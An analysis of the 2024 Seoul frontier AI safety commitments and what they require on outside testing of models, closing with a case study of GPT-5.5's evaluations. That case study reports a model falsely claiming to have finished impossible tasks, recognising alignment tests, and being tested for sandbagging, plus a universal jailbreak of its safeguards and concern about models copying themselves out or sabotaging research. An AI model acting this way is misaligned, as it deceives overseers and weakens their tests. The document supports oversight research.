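# The external testing pledges of the 2024 Seoul summit and the AI developers outside the United States

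## What was signed in Seoul, and by whom

The British and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to assess the severe risks of their most capable models, publish a policy on handling those risks, and maintain a set of safety practices, including testing by outsiders. Nine of the sixteen are headquartered in the United States. The other seven are Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models; Mistral AI in France; Cohere in Canada; the internet company Naver and Samsung Electronics in South Korea; and, in the United Arab Emirates, the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body that releases its language models openly.

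The text sets no penalty for breaking the pledge and provides for no inspector. Anyone checking whether a company kept the pledge has to rely on public evidence, and first needs to know what the company had promised, by what date, and whether it had promised the same thing before.

### Tests, frameworks and institutes

An external evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities or safeguards by people who do not work for its developer. The testers may be academics, a commercial firm, a non-profit or a government body. A capability test might measure how much a model helps someone find and exploit a software flaw. A safeguard test checks whether the model's refusals and filters hold up. A pre-deployment evaluation happens before public release, while a bad result can still delay or change the launch.

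Red-teaming is adversarial evaluation in which testers try to make a model cause or assist harm. It is external when the testers come from outside the company. In a policy paper on frontier AI safety, the UK government described evaluations and red-teaming as ways to improve decisions about training, securing and deploying models.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines safety frameworks as companies' policies for identifying, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These published policies usually centre on a threshold, such as the point at which a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, together with the tests that would show a model had reached it and the safeguards that would then apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that the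 early policies also set conditions for halting development, and that the companies intended to explore third-party oversight.

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests AI models. The British government set up the first one in November 2023 and gave it the task of testing the safety of emerging types of AI (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

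### The White House pledges of 2023

The promise of outside testing began in the United States. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, the original US group. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The first of their eight commitments was to internal and external red-teaming. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would use independent domain experts in testing every major public release within scope. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, its capacity to copy itself, and societal harms such as bias. They would also publish the results of adversarial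 testing. The pledge covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which the White House illustrated with GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, so it excluded every model already on the market.

Eight more companies followed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) summarised their pledge as security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts. Cohere therefore promised external testing eight months before Seoul, the only one of the seven non-American Seoul signatories to have made that promise to the White House. The administration said it had consulted twenty governments on the commitments, including those of Canada, France, South Korea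 and the United Arab Emirates, but not China's.

The Seoul text's paragraph on "current best practices" takes its list from the White House commitments of July 2023. Both lists have eight items in the same order, from red-teaming to using AI to address the world's greatest challenges. The paragraph largely repeated an existing promise for the original US signatories, but it was new for companies such as Zhipu and Samsung.

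### Bletchley and the promise of early access

Britain was meanwhile seeking access to models before their release. In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that nobody had made clear what the companies would share.

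The first AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park that November, and on its second day a smaller group of governments and companies endorsed a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Only Mistral and Google DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, were from outside the United States. In the statement, the governments recognised "their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their own countries, both before and after deployment. Canada, France and South Korea took part. China, home to Zhipu, and the United Arab Emirates, home to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, did not, so they did not accept that role at Bletchley.

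The UK government (2023) advertised the result as a "ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing", but the statement itself is milder. The participants recognised the importance of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. No company promised in it to hand over a model. The firm promise came separately, before the summit, when Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to give the UK institute pre-release access to their latest models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. Mistral was not part of that commitment, and its name on the Bletchley statement should not be read as a promise of access.

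Half a year later, in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had yet to provide the access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* repeated the report on the day of the Seoul announcement, without naming the three. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough given this, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and did not address the missing access.

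The Politico story is press evidence, and the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated it cautiously. The committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called the institute's reported difficulties, "if accurate, a major concern". It also noted that the institute is not a regulator, which helps to explain why the institute depended on the companies' goodwill. In the accompanying press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's reasons. The institute's own account of its work is at least consistent with the Politico story. The April 2024 tests described in its *Fourth progress report*, published shortly before Seoul, were on publicly available models, which outsiders can test without a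 developer's cooperation.

The four companies that promised early access were all American. They had long experience with outside testers, and a specific institute was waiting for their models. The early-access promises were already in difficulty when the Seoul text extended the general norm, which was less demanding, to companies in China, Europe, Canada, Korea and the Gulf.

### The agreement of 21 May 2024 and its deadline

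The Seoul text was published under the names of the two host governments. In AGORA's copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the sixteen organisations accept eight numbered commitments under three headings: managing risk, accountability and transparency. They agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and to explain what they will do when a model approaches one. In the extreme case, they will not develop or deploy the model. The text lists external red-teaming among best practices, and external evaluations among the things a company should consider "as appropriate" when it assesses risk.

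The commitments apply only to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. This is the Chinese government for Zhipu and the French government for Mistral, regardless of which institute has the most testing experience.

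The only firm deadline in the text is for the safety framework, which each organisation was to publish "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". That summit, the AI Action Summit, opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, giving the original signatories a little under nine months. The text sets no date for external testing, so a company that had arranged none by February 2025 had not missed a deadline.

The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, emphasised the companies' geographic spread, called the agreement a world first and singled out Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. It also printed comments from people at or advising thirteen of the sixteen companies, all except Mistral, Naver and Samsung. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of "robust safety measures", and Kiril Evtimov of G42 of safety frameworks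 and transparent governance. Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute stressed trust and open-source release. Aidan Gomez of Cohere wanted to prioritise the most likely problems and listed disinformation, data security and bias among the pressing concerns. None of the four mentioned testing by outsiders, though Anthropic's representative did refer to work with external experts. Such quotations are written as a courtesy and prove little about intent, but they do not show that these companies saw outside testing as a main part of what they had agreed to.

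The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the commitments in the same release, added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

### The later joiners

The list grew once more before the deadline, when the UK government updated the landing page for the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, identified the new signatories that day as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. Until then Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory, and DeepSeek did not join.

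The date is that of the government's update, and the four may have agreed somewhat earlier. Going by that date, they had three days until the Paris summit. The 2024 text had no rule for latecomers, so it is doubtful whether the February deadline can fairly bind them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, lists all four among twenty signatories, twelve of them with a framework on severe risks.

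| Signatory | Headquarters | Joined | Earlier pledges on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | United States | 21 May 2024 | White House, July 2023; Bletchley statement (as Amazon Web Services) |
| Anthropic | United States | 21 May 2024 | White House, July 2023; Bletchley statement; early access for the UK institute |
| Cohere | Canada | 21 May 2024 | White House, September 2023 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | 21 May 2024 | None of these |
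| Google | United States | 21 May 2024 | White House, July 2023; Bletchley statement; early access for the UK institute |
| IBM | United States | 21 May 2024 | White House, September 2023 |
| Inflection AI | United States | 21 May 2024 | White House, July 2023; Bletchley statement |
| Meta | United States | 21 May 2024 | White House, July 2023; Bletchley statement |
| Microsoft | United States | 21 May 2024 | White House, July 2023; Bletchley statement; early access for the UK institute |
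| Mistral AI | France | 21 May 2024 | Bletchley statement |
| Naver | South Korea | 21 May 2024 | None of these |
| OpenAI | United States | 21 May 2024 | White House, July 2023; Bletchley statement; early access for the UK institute |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | 21 May 2024 | None of these |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | 21 May 2024 | None of these |
| xAI | United States | 21 May 2024 | Bletchley statement |
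| Zhipu | China | 21 May 2024 | None of these |
| 01.AI | China | 7 February 2025 | None of these |
| Magic | United States | 7 February 2025 | None of these |
| MiniMax | China | 7 February 2025 | None of these |
| Nvidia | United States | 7 February 2025 | White House, September 2023 |

Every American company among the first sixteen had made at least one earlier pledge on testing. Five of the seven others had made none.

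### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May 2024, fourteen companies announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at the Global AI Forum, a side event of the summit. The pledge is easily confused with the Seoul commitments, which eight of the fourteen, including Cohere, Naver and Samsung, had agreed to the day before. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) lists all fourteen. Naver, Kakao, Samsung Electronics, KT, SK Telecom and LG AI Research are South Korean, and Cohere is Canadian. The other seven, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Adobe, IBM and Salesforce, are American. Cisco joined in August. Zhipu, Mistral, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute did not join the Business Pledge.

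The business pledge covers more subjects than the Seoul commitments and is more loosely worded. Much of the text, which "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) reproduces in full, deals with investment, training, support for start-ups and fair access to AI services. On testing, the companies commit themselves to internal policies that "consider results from external evaluations", for example by a domestic AI safety institute, "where appropriate". They do not set risk thresholds, promise to halt a dangerous model, or commit to publishing a framework by any date. The pledge recognises the Seoul commitments only as one of several initiatives that the companies will work in line with.

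Press reports did not distinguish between the two texts. TRT World wrote that leading AI firms had pledged in Seoul to develop their technology safely, which fits either text. LG, SK Telecom, KT and Kakao agreed only to the Business Pledge, so a "Seoul pledge" by any of them must mean that one. Naver and Samsung agreed to both, and their duty to publish a safety framework comes from the other text, dated 21 May.

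## What the text requires on outside testing

Four passages of the Seoul commitments deal with testing by outsiders. The companies promise to have outsiders test their models only in the preamble, where external red-teaming is one item in a list. They also agree to consider the results of external evaluations (commitment I), to be open about how they carry out the other commitments (commitment VII), and to explain what part outsiders play (commitment VIII).

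### External red-teaming in the preamble

In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the companies "affirm their commitment to implement current best practices" in frontier AI safety. The first practice listed is "internal and external red-teaming" of frontier models "for severe and novel threats". This obliges a company to test its models and to have outsiders do some of the testing. Unlike Commitments I, II and VII, this promise is not qualified by "as appropriate".

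The promise does not say when testing must happen, so a company could bring in testers after release. It also sets no minimum standard for the testers' qualifications or the length of their work, and does not require companies to publish the findings. A company could probably satisfy the wording by hiring a contractor to spend one week trying to get a chatbot to help with a nerve agent. An outside audit for bias would probably not be enough, because the list covers societal risks in a separate item on research.

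The promise of external red-teaming is in the preamble, outside the numbered commitments. Commitment VI requires companies to assign staff and resources to commitments I to V, and commitment VII requires them to report publicly on commitments I to VI, so neither covers the preamble. A company that arranged external red-teaming without disclosing it would still have kept the promise, so silence alone does not prove that no testing took place.

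The placement of external red-teaming among the best practices also supports a stricter reading. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach to commitments I to VIII, as long as they publish their reasons. That reservation does not mention the best practices, so a company cannot cite it to drop external red-teaming.

The same list contains a looser promise, to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Companies often do this with a bug bounty, a payment to anyone who reports a flaw. A bounty doesn't guarantee that any outsider will look for flaws, so a company that offers one but has no outside testers has kept this promise but not the one on outside testing.

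### Commitment I: considering results

Commitment I begins with a firm duty for companies to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole lifecycle, "including before deploying" them. The wording on outside testing is softer. Risk assessments "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", but this sentence doesn't oblige a company to produce any results, so if no outsider has tested the model, there are no external results to consider. If a university has tested the public version on its own initiative, the company should take the findings into account as far as it thinks appropriate.

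The text suggests three kinds of evaluator: independent third parties, the companies' home governments, and other bodies that those governments "deem appropriate". The British institute therefore has no special standing with any of the seven signatories outside the United States. It could presumably test their models as an independent third party or at a home government's suggestion, but Zhipu or Mistral could refuse a British request for access without breaching commitment I. Under commitment II, governments and other "trusted actors" also help define risk thresholds, but this role involves no testing.

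The signatories did not define "deploying", which left room for dispute when Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 without a safety report. According to PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by an activist group, Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental". In August, 63 British parliamentarians objected in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, that a company has deployed a frontier model once anyone on the internet can use it. The parliamentarians have the stronger argument, because on Google's view a company could postpone its pre-deployment assessment simply by labelling the release differently.

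### Commitments VII and VIII: disclosing and explaining

Commitment VII requires a company to report publicly on how it carries out commitments I to VI, but it does not require any testing. A company may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and Computer Weekly called the transparency promise limited for this reason. The exception is narrower than a general right to secrecy, because the company has to weigh the harm of disclosure against the benefit. It could reasonably withhold a working method for getting round a model's safeguards, but it would find it much harder to justify withholding the fact that an outsider had tested the model.

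Companies "should still share" the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". The public can hardly check whether they do. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the British institute access to their latest models before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests or can access (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). For the seven companies outside the United States, a researcher would need an answer from the Chinese, French, Canadian, South Korean or Emirati government.

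Commitment VIII is the most specific passage on the role of outsiders, and it only requires a company to explain "how, if at all, external actors" help assess the risks of its models, judge whether its safety framework is adequate, and check whether it follows the framework. The passage contains no commercial exception and no "as appropriate" qualifier, but the words "if at all" allow a company to answer that no outsider does any of this.

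The passage also omits the word "publicly", so a company might claim that a private letter to a ministry is enough. That claim would be hard to defend, since the external actors in commitment VIII include academics, civil society and the public.

How much detail a company owes is less clear, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is again the best test. Google's first safety report on the model, published on 16 April 2025, did not mention external testing. A revision twelve days later referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. Fortune (2025) reported that journalists had already asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, and that Google's statement did not address the question.

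PauseAI concluded that Google had "explicitly violated" commitment VIII but only the "spirit" of commitment I. At the end of August, a Google spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that the British institute and other third parties had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

Under the wording of commitment VIII, PauseAI's charge was sound in April, because mentioning unnamed testers does not explain how, if at all, governments take part. By the end of August, five months after release, Google had given at least an outline of an explanation. Commitment VIII sets no deadline, so Google could say that it explained late but did not breach the commitment.

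### What changed from the White House text

The Seoul list of best practices repeats the headings of the White House commitments of July 2023 but leaves out nearly all of the explanation below each one. Those explanations contain most of the duty, such as which releases to test and whom to involve.

The eight companies that joined in September 2023, including Cohere, agreed to an intermediate version with slightly different wording, which is set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023).

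| | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative models more powerful overall than any on the market | Generative models more powerful overall than the company's own best | General-purpose models that equal or surpass the most advanced |
| Who does the red-teaming | Staff and outsiders, including independent domain experts | Same | Staff and outsiders |
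| Which releases | All major public releases within scope | Same | Not stated |
| Threats | Weapons, hacking, tool use, self-copying, societal risks | Same, where relevant to the model and its use | "Severe and novel threats" |
| Publishing test results | Yes, in a report on each significant release | Same | Not stated |
| Explaining the role of outsiders | Not required | Not required | Required by commitment VIII |

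The loss of the rule on publishing results probably matters most to anyone checking compliance. In Seoul, the companies promised to report a model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, but that promise does not mention tests.

The expectation that testing comes before release also became weaker. In the White House fact sheet of July 2023, in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised internal and external security testing of AI systems "before their release". The full text was less direct but referred to adversarial testing of a model's "fitness for deployment". In the Seoul text, only the company's own risk assessment has to come before deployment.

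The Seoul text is stronger than the July 2023 one in other respects. It adds thresholds, a published framework, a promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay too high, and a duty to explain how outsiders take part, including in reviews of the framework and of the company's adherence to it. Its scope is also slightly wider, since it covers models that only match the best existing ones.

PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that the White House's July 2023 commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The Seoul text suggests possible evaluators but still does not appoint any.

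### Three readings of the promise

Taken together, these passages allow a weak, a middle and a strong reading.

On the weak reading, a company only has to explain what outsiders do. The words "if at all" in commitment VIII support this reading, because they seem pointless if every signatory has already promised to use outside testers. The hedges in commitment I also support it. The British government's later remarks fit too, though they are weak evidence. Asked in July 2025 how it would help ensure that signatories kept their commitments, the minister Feryal Clark mentioned discussions about safety frameworks but not outside tests (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

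The weak reading makes the phrase on external red-teaming meaningless, and the words "if at all" can be explained without it. Commitment VIII also covers reviews of the framework and of the company's adherence to it, which no signatory had promised to open to outsiders, so "if at all" can apply to those reviews. A company can also have a duty to test and a separate duty to admit that it has not tested.

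The middle reading adds external red-teaming of frontier models to the duty to explain, because the preamble says the companies committed themselves to "implement" this practice. The law firm Freshfields also counts external red-teaming among the commitments that each company gave. The red-teaming item at the start of the list is concrete, even though the list ends with a promise to help address "the world's greatest challenges", which no company could ever be shown to have broken. A sceptic could cite that promise as evidence that the whole list only expresses goodwill, but one vague item does not make the others vague. The more serious weakness of the middle reading is its low standard. A company that used no outside testers would fail to meet it, but a token evaluation would satisfy it as well as a thorough one.

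The strong reading requires independent evaluation before release, and the best argument for it rests on the pledge's purpose. The companies promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and evidence that arrives after release comes too late for that decision. This matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, its numerical parameters, because anyone can then download and keep them. Governments seemed to want something similar. The day after the companies' announcement, 27 countries and the EU issued a statement that included promoting "credible external evaluations", as Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported.

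The wording does not support the strong reading, however. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google came close to it when they listed safety tests "before deploying" with input from "independent third-party evaluators" among Google's promises. The first phrase comes from the sentence of commitment I that sets a firm duty to assess risks, and the second from a separate sentence that only advises companies to consider results. The letter also kept the words "as appropriate". The governments' statement was their own promise and did not bind any company.

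Whether a developer met the pledge can depend on which reading applies, the middle or the strong. Google told Time magazine in August 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the British institute only after the model's release. Testing after release can count towards the middle reading but cannot satisfy the strong one.

The middle reading fits the text best because it gives every passage a purpose without joining separate sentences. The weak reading is still useful as a minimum, because a company that has neither tested nor explained has failed to meet the pledge under any reading.

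### The frontier definition as a way out

All three readings apply only if the company has a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the most advanced models. A company whose best model trails the leaders can therefore argue that it has nothing to red-team and no results to consider, and even that it owes no explanation under commitment VIII.

The restriction to frontier models comes from the White House text of July 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, found that announcement notable for explicitly targeting such models. The limit mainly excluded older and smaller products for the seven American companies that made those first commitments, but it may exclude every product of a company that has never led the field.

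Nobody administers the definition, and the text does not name a benchmark, a date for the comparison or a margin within which one model "matches" another. The definition is also relative, so the bar rises as the leading models improve. A model that would have led the field in May 2024 could fall outside the definition two years later and still be just as capable of helping someone build a weapon. The thresholds in commitment II are supposed to mark risks that are intolerable in themselves, yet a company could be excused from testing a model that exceeds the company's own thresholds because a rival has released a better one.

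OpenAI made an argument of this kind in 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", Nolan reported. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not qualify because its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, scored higher on many benchmarks.

Naver's first safety framework made a similar distinction. NAVER (2024) defined frontier AI as systems with the top capabilities available now or in the near future, and set the goal of evaluating them every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. A separate category, "hyperscale AI", had no evaluation cycle, so Naver's classification of a model determined whether a regular evaluation was due. Naver has since issued a second version with a different structure.

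A company that signed the Seoul text is still in a weak position to argue that none of it applies to them. The sixteen organisations undertook to develop "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, which implies that they had such models or expected to have them. The duty to publish a safety framework falls on the organisation, not on a particular model, and has its own deadline, so having a model that lags behind the frontier is a poor excuse for not publishing one. The companies also accepted the publicity around the announcement, in which the British government presented them as leading developers.

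A company may sensibly promise in advance to follow certain rules once its models are good enough, and it would be odd to punish it for signing early. It can reasonably claim to be exempt because a model is not yet good enough, provided it does so openly, names the model and gives the comparison it relies on. The claim is much less convincing when the company has advertised the same model as a match for the best. Google, for instance, could not have made it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". A company's launch announcement is therefore worth checking before accepting the exemption. If the company has never claimed the exemption, others have little reason to claim it on the company's behalf.

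Cohere (2025) called its policy a "Secure AI Frontier Model Framework" and linked it to the Seoul summit, so it can hardly reject the frontier label. It narrowed the risks instead, stating that it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems of businesses and governments. Cohere's September 2023 pledge to the White House also covers any generative model more powerful than the company's own previous best, however far that model trails the leaders.

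### A worked case

Suppose an invented signatory, Northlight, releases a general-purpose model and advertises it as equal to the best on the market. Its own staff have tested whether the model would help with weapons or hacking. Northlight published its safety framework on time and states in it that nobody outside the company has tested its models, reviewed the framework or checked whether the company follows it.

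On the weak reading, Northlight has kept its promise on outside involvement, because its statement answers all three parts of commitment VIII. If it had mentioned only model testing, it would still owe an explanation on the other two. Commitment I does not change this conclusion, because there are no external findings for Northlight to consider. There would be if a university tested the released model and published the results.

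On the middle reading, Northlight has broken its promise, although the date of the breach is debatable. The preamble sets no date for external red-teaming, so on release day Northlight could say that outside testing is still to come. It can no longer say this once it has replaced the model and no outsider has ever red-teamed the old one. If Northlight announces that it has no plans to use outside testers, it has broken the promise even before it replaces the model. Disclosing this satisfies commitment VIII but does not make up for the missing tests.

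On the strong reading, releasing a model without outside testing breaks the promise for that model, even if Northlight invites a team of experts a week later and publishes everything they find.

If Northlight instead described the model as a cheap alternative to the leading ones, and independent benchmarks confirmed that it was well behind them, Northlight would have a good claim to the frontier exemption on all three readings. Its public statement would then be more than the Seoul text required for that model. If Northlight had also signed the September 2023 White House commitments, it would still owe external red-teaming, provided the model was a major release and its most powerful yet.

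## What counts as an external evaluation the company arranged

To judge a company by the middle reading of the Seoul text (external red-teaming) or the strong one (independent evaluation before release), one has to decide which activities count, because companies use the phrase "external testing" for anything from a government laboratory attacking a model's safeguards to a panel of advisers giving its opinion. Six questions sort these activities:

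1. Did the company commission the test or agree to it?
2. Did the test take place before public release?
3. What access did the testers have?
4. Did the test cover severe risks?
5. Was the tester independent of the company in money and governance?
6. Did the tester or the company publish anything about it?

### How to answer the questions

A company has arranged a test if it hired the tester or agreed to the tester's request, usually by handing over an early version of the model or one without its safeguards. Selling access to the public does not count as agreement. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, relies partly on companies' survey answers about whether they had commissioned independent organisations to test their best models. Tests a company agreed to must also count, because government institutes do not usually work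 for hire and the Seoul text lists home governments among the possible evaluators.

Public release is the dividing line for timing, though release inside the company can come earlier and has its own risks. The version tested also matters. Testers often receive a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model that the company is still training. The UK AI Security Institute described an independent evaluation as a "snapshot" of a system, and a snapshot of an early checkpoint is weaker evidence about the product that customers eventually use.

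The survey in the index ranks access in five steps, from lowest to highest: the ordinary public interface with its filters on, the same interface with the filters off, a "helpful-only" model that answers harmful requests, an interface for retraining the model, and direct access to its weights or internal activations. The level matters because a tester who asks for help with a pathogen and gets a refusal learns something about the safeguards, but little about what the model could do if someone got round them. In comments on draft EU rules for evaluating general-purpose models, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that tests through an interface alone cannot identify some systemic risks, and supported giving evaluators access to weights and hosting infrastructure.

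Time and computing budget limit testers too. When the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it allowed up to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, for each attempt at its longest hacking exercises. Performance was still improving at that limit, according to the system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards. A tester with a much smaller token limit would probably have underestimated the model.

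In practice, the "severe and novel threats" in the Seoul text are mainly help with biological or chemical weapons, serious hacking, and behaviour that could let a model escape its developer's control. An evaluation needs to test for only one of these risks to count.

Independence is a matter of degree. A tester that belongs to the developer's corporate group is not independent, and a state laboratory is not clearly independent of a developer that the same state owns. Payment alone should not disqualify a tester, because few private evaluators could work without it. A proposal in Tech Policy Press described philanthropic funding for outside assessments as unpredictable and insufficient, and called on frontier companies to pay into a common fund instead. Until a fund like that exists, a fee is acceptable if it does not depend on the result, but the company should disclose it.

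Publication can be brief, since the tester's name, the model and the main findings are enough to let others judge the work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, allows evaluators to withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. That is a good reason to keep the prompts secret, but not the tester's identity. A company that publishes nothing does not break the pledge by doing so, but others cannot check its claim.

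### Four verdicts

The answers lead to one of four verdicts on a model:

- Arranged and evidenced: the company commissioned or agreed to a test for severe risks, and the public knows who tested which model. In addition, either the tester has confirmed the work or the company has published findings specific enough for the tester to dispute.
- Arranged on the company's word only: the company claims that outsiders tested the model for severe risks, but one of those elements is missing.
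- Tested by outsiders without the company's arrangement: someone tested the model for severe risks using only what was available to the public.
- No evidence found: there is no public sign of any such test.

Each company gets the best verdict that any of its frontier models has received since the company signed. Tests for ordinary harms don't affect the verdict. A verdict of "no evidence found" describes only the public record.

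A company that receives the first verdict meets the middle reading, and also the strong reading if independent testers did the work before release. A company that receives the third verdict meets neither, because the companies promised to implement external red-teaming and can't claim credit for testing they didn't arrange.

The line between the first two verdicts is the hardest to draw, since most published evidence comes from the developer. In the previous edition of its index, from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's statement that outsiders had tested a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks and had finished before the model was widely used inside the company. If so, xAI gave its testers more time than OpenAI gave anyone for GPT-5.5, and at an earlier stage. But xAI did not name any testers, so nobody could contradict its account, and the verdict is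 "on the company's word only".

### GPT-5.5 under the six questions

GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship model in spring 2026, is a good test of the method because the Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with diverse external testing and wrote a more detailed entry on this model than on any other company's. OpenAI arranged the work. SecureBio, a non-profit, tested the model's biological capabilities, and Irregular, a security company, tested its hacking capabilities. Apollo Research looked for deception and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also took part. The entry lists METR too, but METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI said METR had limited capacity and was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment of AI research ability and loss of control.

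The tests covered severe risks and produced findings unflattering to the company. In OpenAI's system card, the British institute's testers reported that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. Irregular found that it solved seven of eleven long hacking scenarios, compared with five for the previous model. When Apollo gave the model an impossible programming task, it falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model. Apollo also found signs in 22% of samples that the model recognised it was being tested for alignment, which makes good behaviour in such tests harder to interpret.

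The survey answers give only the maximum access that any tester received. The longest continuous access was more than two weeks and at most three, and the highest level was a helpful-only model. SecureBio had less access, working from 2 to 9 April on two checkpoints. The content filters were off, but the model itself still refused often enough to limit one of the tests. Both government institutes received a version with reduced refusals. SecureBio's checkpoints also differed slightly from the model that OpenAI released, so SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the public version.

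The British institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided was misconfigured. OpenAI reported that the final set-up blocked every severe jailbreak that its other outside red-teamers had found and verified. The public has no independent confirmation that this set-up blocks the institute's jailbreak.

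All this happened before public release, but the outside tests finished only after OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.5 broadly inside the company. The same was true of GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI itself made the best argument against this order when it wrote in its survey answers that internal deployment becomes a risk of its own once a model is highly capable at hacking, because such a model could more plausibly copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for hacking. Meta reported that outsiders finished testing its Muse Spark model before broad internal use, so testing first is feasible. OpenAI could reasonably say, however, that "deploying" in the Seoul text refers to release to customers.

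The outside assessors also varied in their independence. OpenAI listed financial ties to all of them except CAISI, the British institute and METR. Three of the five named groups behind the capability and deception tests therefore had some financial connection with the company, although OpenAI reported no governance ties with any of them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers every outside assessor payment, free use of its models or both, and that payment never depends on the results. METR disclosed that its access to non-public models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported.

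OpenAI published a good deal about GPT-5.5, but it has the final say on what the system card contains. It shows testers its summaries before release so that they can correct errors. Outsiders may publish freely about tests they run on the released model, but for work done before release they sign a confidentiality agreement and need written approval to publish. OpenAI's published contract excerpts define non-public models to include versions and snapshots not released to the public. Read literally, this definition could keep results from an early checkpoint confidential after the finished model is on sale, for up to two years under one excerpt and longer for trade secrets.

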